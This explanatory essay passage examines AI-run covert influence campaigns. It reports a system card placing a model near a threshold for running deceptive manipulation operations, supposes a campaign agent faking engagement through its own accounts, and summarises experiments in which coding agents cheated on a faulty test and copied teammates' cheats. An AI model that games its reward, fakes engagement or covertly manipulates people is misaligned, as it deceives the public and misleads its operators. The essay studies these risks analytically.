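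In July, Anthropic considered Opus 5 well below what an autonomous operation would require. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, puts that model's scores within the range associated with "Tier 2", the company's higher threshold for harmful manipulation. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight. It can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

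Anthropic nevertheless classified the result as inconclusive, for two good reasons. The model scored so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between models near the threshold. Claude also played the simulated users whom the campaign targeted, so the test cannot show whether a person would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief. Claude's campaigns may work better on these simulated users than on people, because the writer and the readers share the same training.

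The model could track metrics, but Anthropic does not report whether these included responses from the model's own accounts, or whether the model changed its messages because of the metrics. The scores are therefore not evidence that a model can learn what persuades an audience, though they are good evidence that it can keep a campaign running through bans and other setbacks. Models with full safety training refused the tasks, so the results mainly concern operators who have a comparably capable model without those safeguards.

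### Would an agent fake its own engagement?

Suppose the software running the tram campaign has thirty accounts and instructions to maximise replies. Choosing message B over message A brings 10 extra replies from residents on average. Having its other 29 accounts reply once each adds 29 every time, whichever message it posts. Software that tries both will find that replying to its own posts adds almost three times as many replies as choosing the better message.

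Computer scientists use the term reward hacking for getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded, as the boat-racing agent did when it circled a lagoon. Whether manufactured engagement counts as reward hacking depends on what the operator wanted. Orlando and colleagues told their agents to make a hashtag as visible as possible, so sharing one another's posts was a reasonable way to follow that instruction. If an operator wanted residents to respond and measured this by counting replies, the same behaviour would defeat the purpose.

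*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how readily agents exploit a faulty measure. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade any trick to get past the tests. Agents could act honestly, by submitting correct code and failing or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

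Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone, while 33 per cent of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by teammates. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when they received that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they did not. In an influence operation, the equivalent might be an instruction that a post with 100 replies counts as a success.

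Cheating also spread. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent within three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

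The results depended heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Claude models do not always cheat less than OpenAI models, however. Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

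Vaid's tasks differ from influence work in ways that could make cheating either less or more likely in a campaign. The temptation to cheat may be weaker in a campaign because an honest post can win some real replies, whereas honest code could never pass the faulty test. Vaid's agents could also read the code of a teammate's working cheat, and in most experiments Vaid had planted the first one. An agent that sees only a teammate's high reply count would have to guess how the teammate got it. But the programming agents had a clear rule against cheating, which an agent already posing as thirty residents may not have. Even with such a rule, it might not see why another fake reply was worse than those it had already written.

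At least some models would probably fake engagement if they controlled many accounts and their reward depended on the displayed total. None of these studies tested this directly. If the operator stopped counting replies from the campaign's own accounts, this particular method would no longer raise their reward.

This possibility also complicates investigations. When a person runs every account, heavy self-engagement suggests that somebody ordered it, but in an automated campaign the software may have found the tactic by itself. The engagement totals may then mislead the operator as much as anyone else.

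### From engagement to changed opinion

To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it, a distinction that *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes from the political scientist John Zaller. A view or a reply is some evidence that a real person received the message, but no evidence that they accepted it. People reply to posts they find outrageous and like posts they already agreed with.

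To find out whether people accept a message, researchers ask them what they think. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven AI models in survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Such experiments are much better evidence of persuasion than like counts, although survey participants pay more attention than people scrolling past a post.

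Covert persuasion over a longer period seems to do far less. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot quietly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points. Secrecy may not fully explain the gap, because someone who rarely mentions economic policy would have heard few of the covert arguments. But most fake accounts on social media get much less of a person's attention than a chatbot does in eight weeks, so it is sensible to plan for an effect of 1 point.

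An effect that small is hard to detect. Suppose the tram campaign wants to know whether its posts have raised opposition to the tram from 50 to 51 per cent. It would need one group of residents who saw the posts and a similar group who did not, and would ask each person whether they oppose the tram. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

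where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares opposed in the two groups. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the survey 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change if it is real. With shares of 0.50 and 0.51, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or about 39,000 people per group. A change of 21 points would take only about 80.

An experiment that split 3,160 people into two equal groups could reliably detect a change of about 5 percentage points on a yes/no question. Experiments can detect smaller changes by asking the same people before and after, or by using a finer scale than yes or no, because both remove some of the variation between people that is unrelated to the treatment. But a campaign on a public platform cannot choose at random which residents see its posts, so it has no comparable group to survey.

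Like counts are free, arrive within minutes and need no control group, but they don't measure persuasion. Suppose 100,000 residents see each of two posts, and half of them already oppose the tram. The post about taxes gets 1,000 likes, all from opponents, and changes nobody's mind. The post about noise gets 250 likes, and 1,000 people who read it without responding turn against the tram. Software that learns from likes will choose the post about taxes. All the likes are real, and the gap of 750 is far too large to be chance, so collecting more data would only reinforce the wrong choice. Donati and Song's experiments point to the same danger, since hostile comments increased engagement in one and reduced donations in the other.

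Engagement might still be a usable substitute for measured persuasion if posts that drew more engagement usually persuaded more people. Testing this would require measuring persuasion directly for many messages. A yes/no survey would need about 157,000 people per message to distinguish a shift in opinion of 1 percentage point from a shift of half a point.
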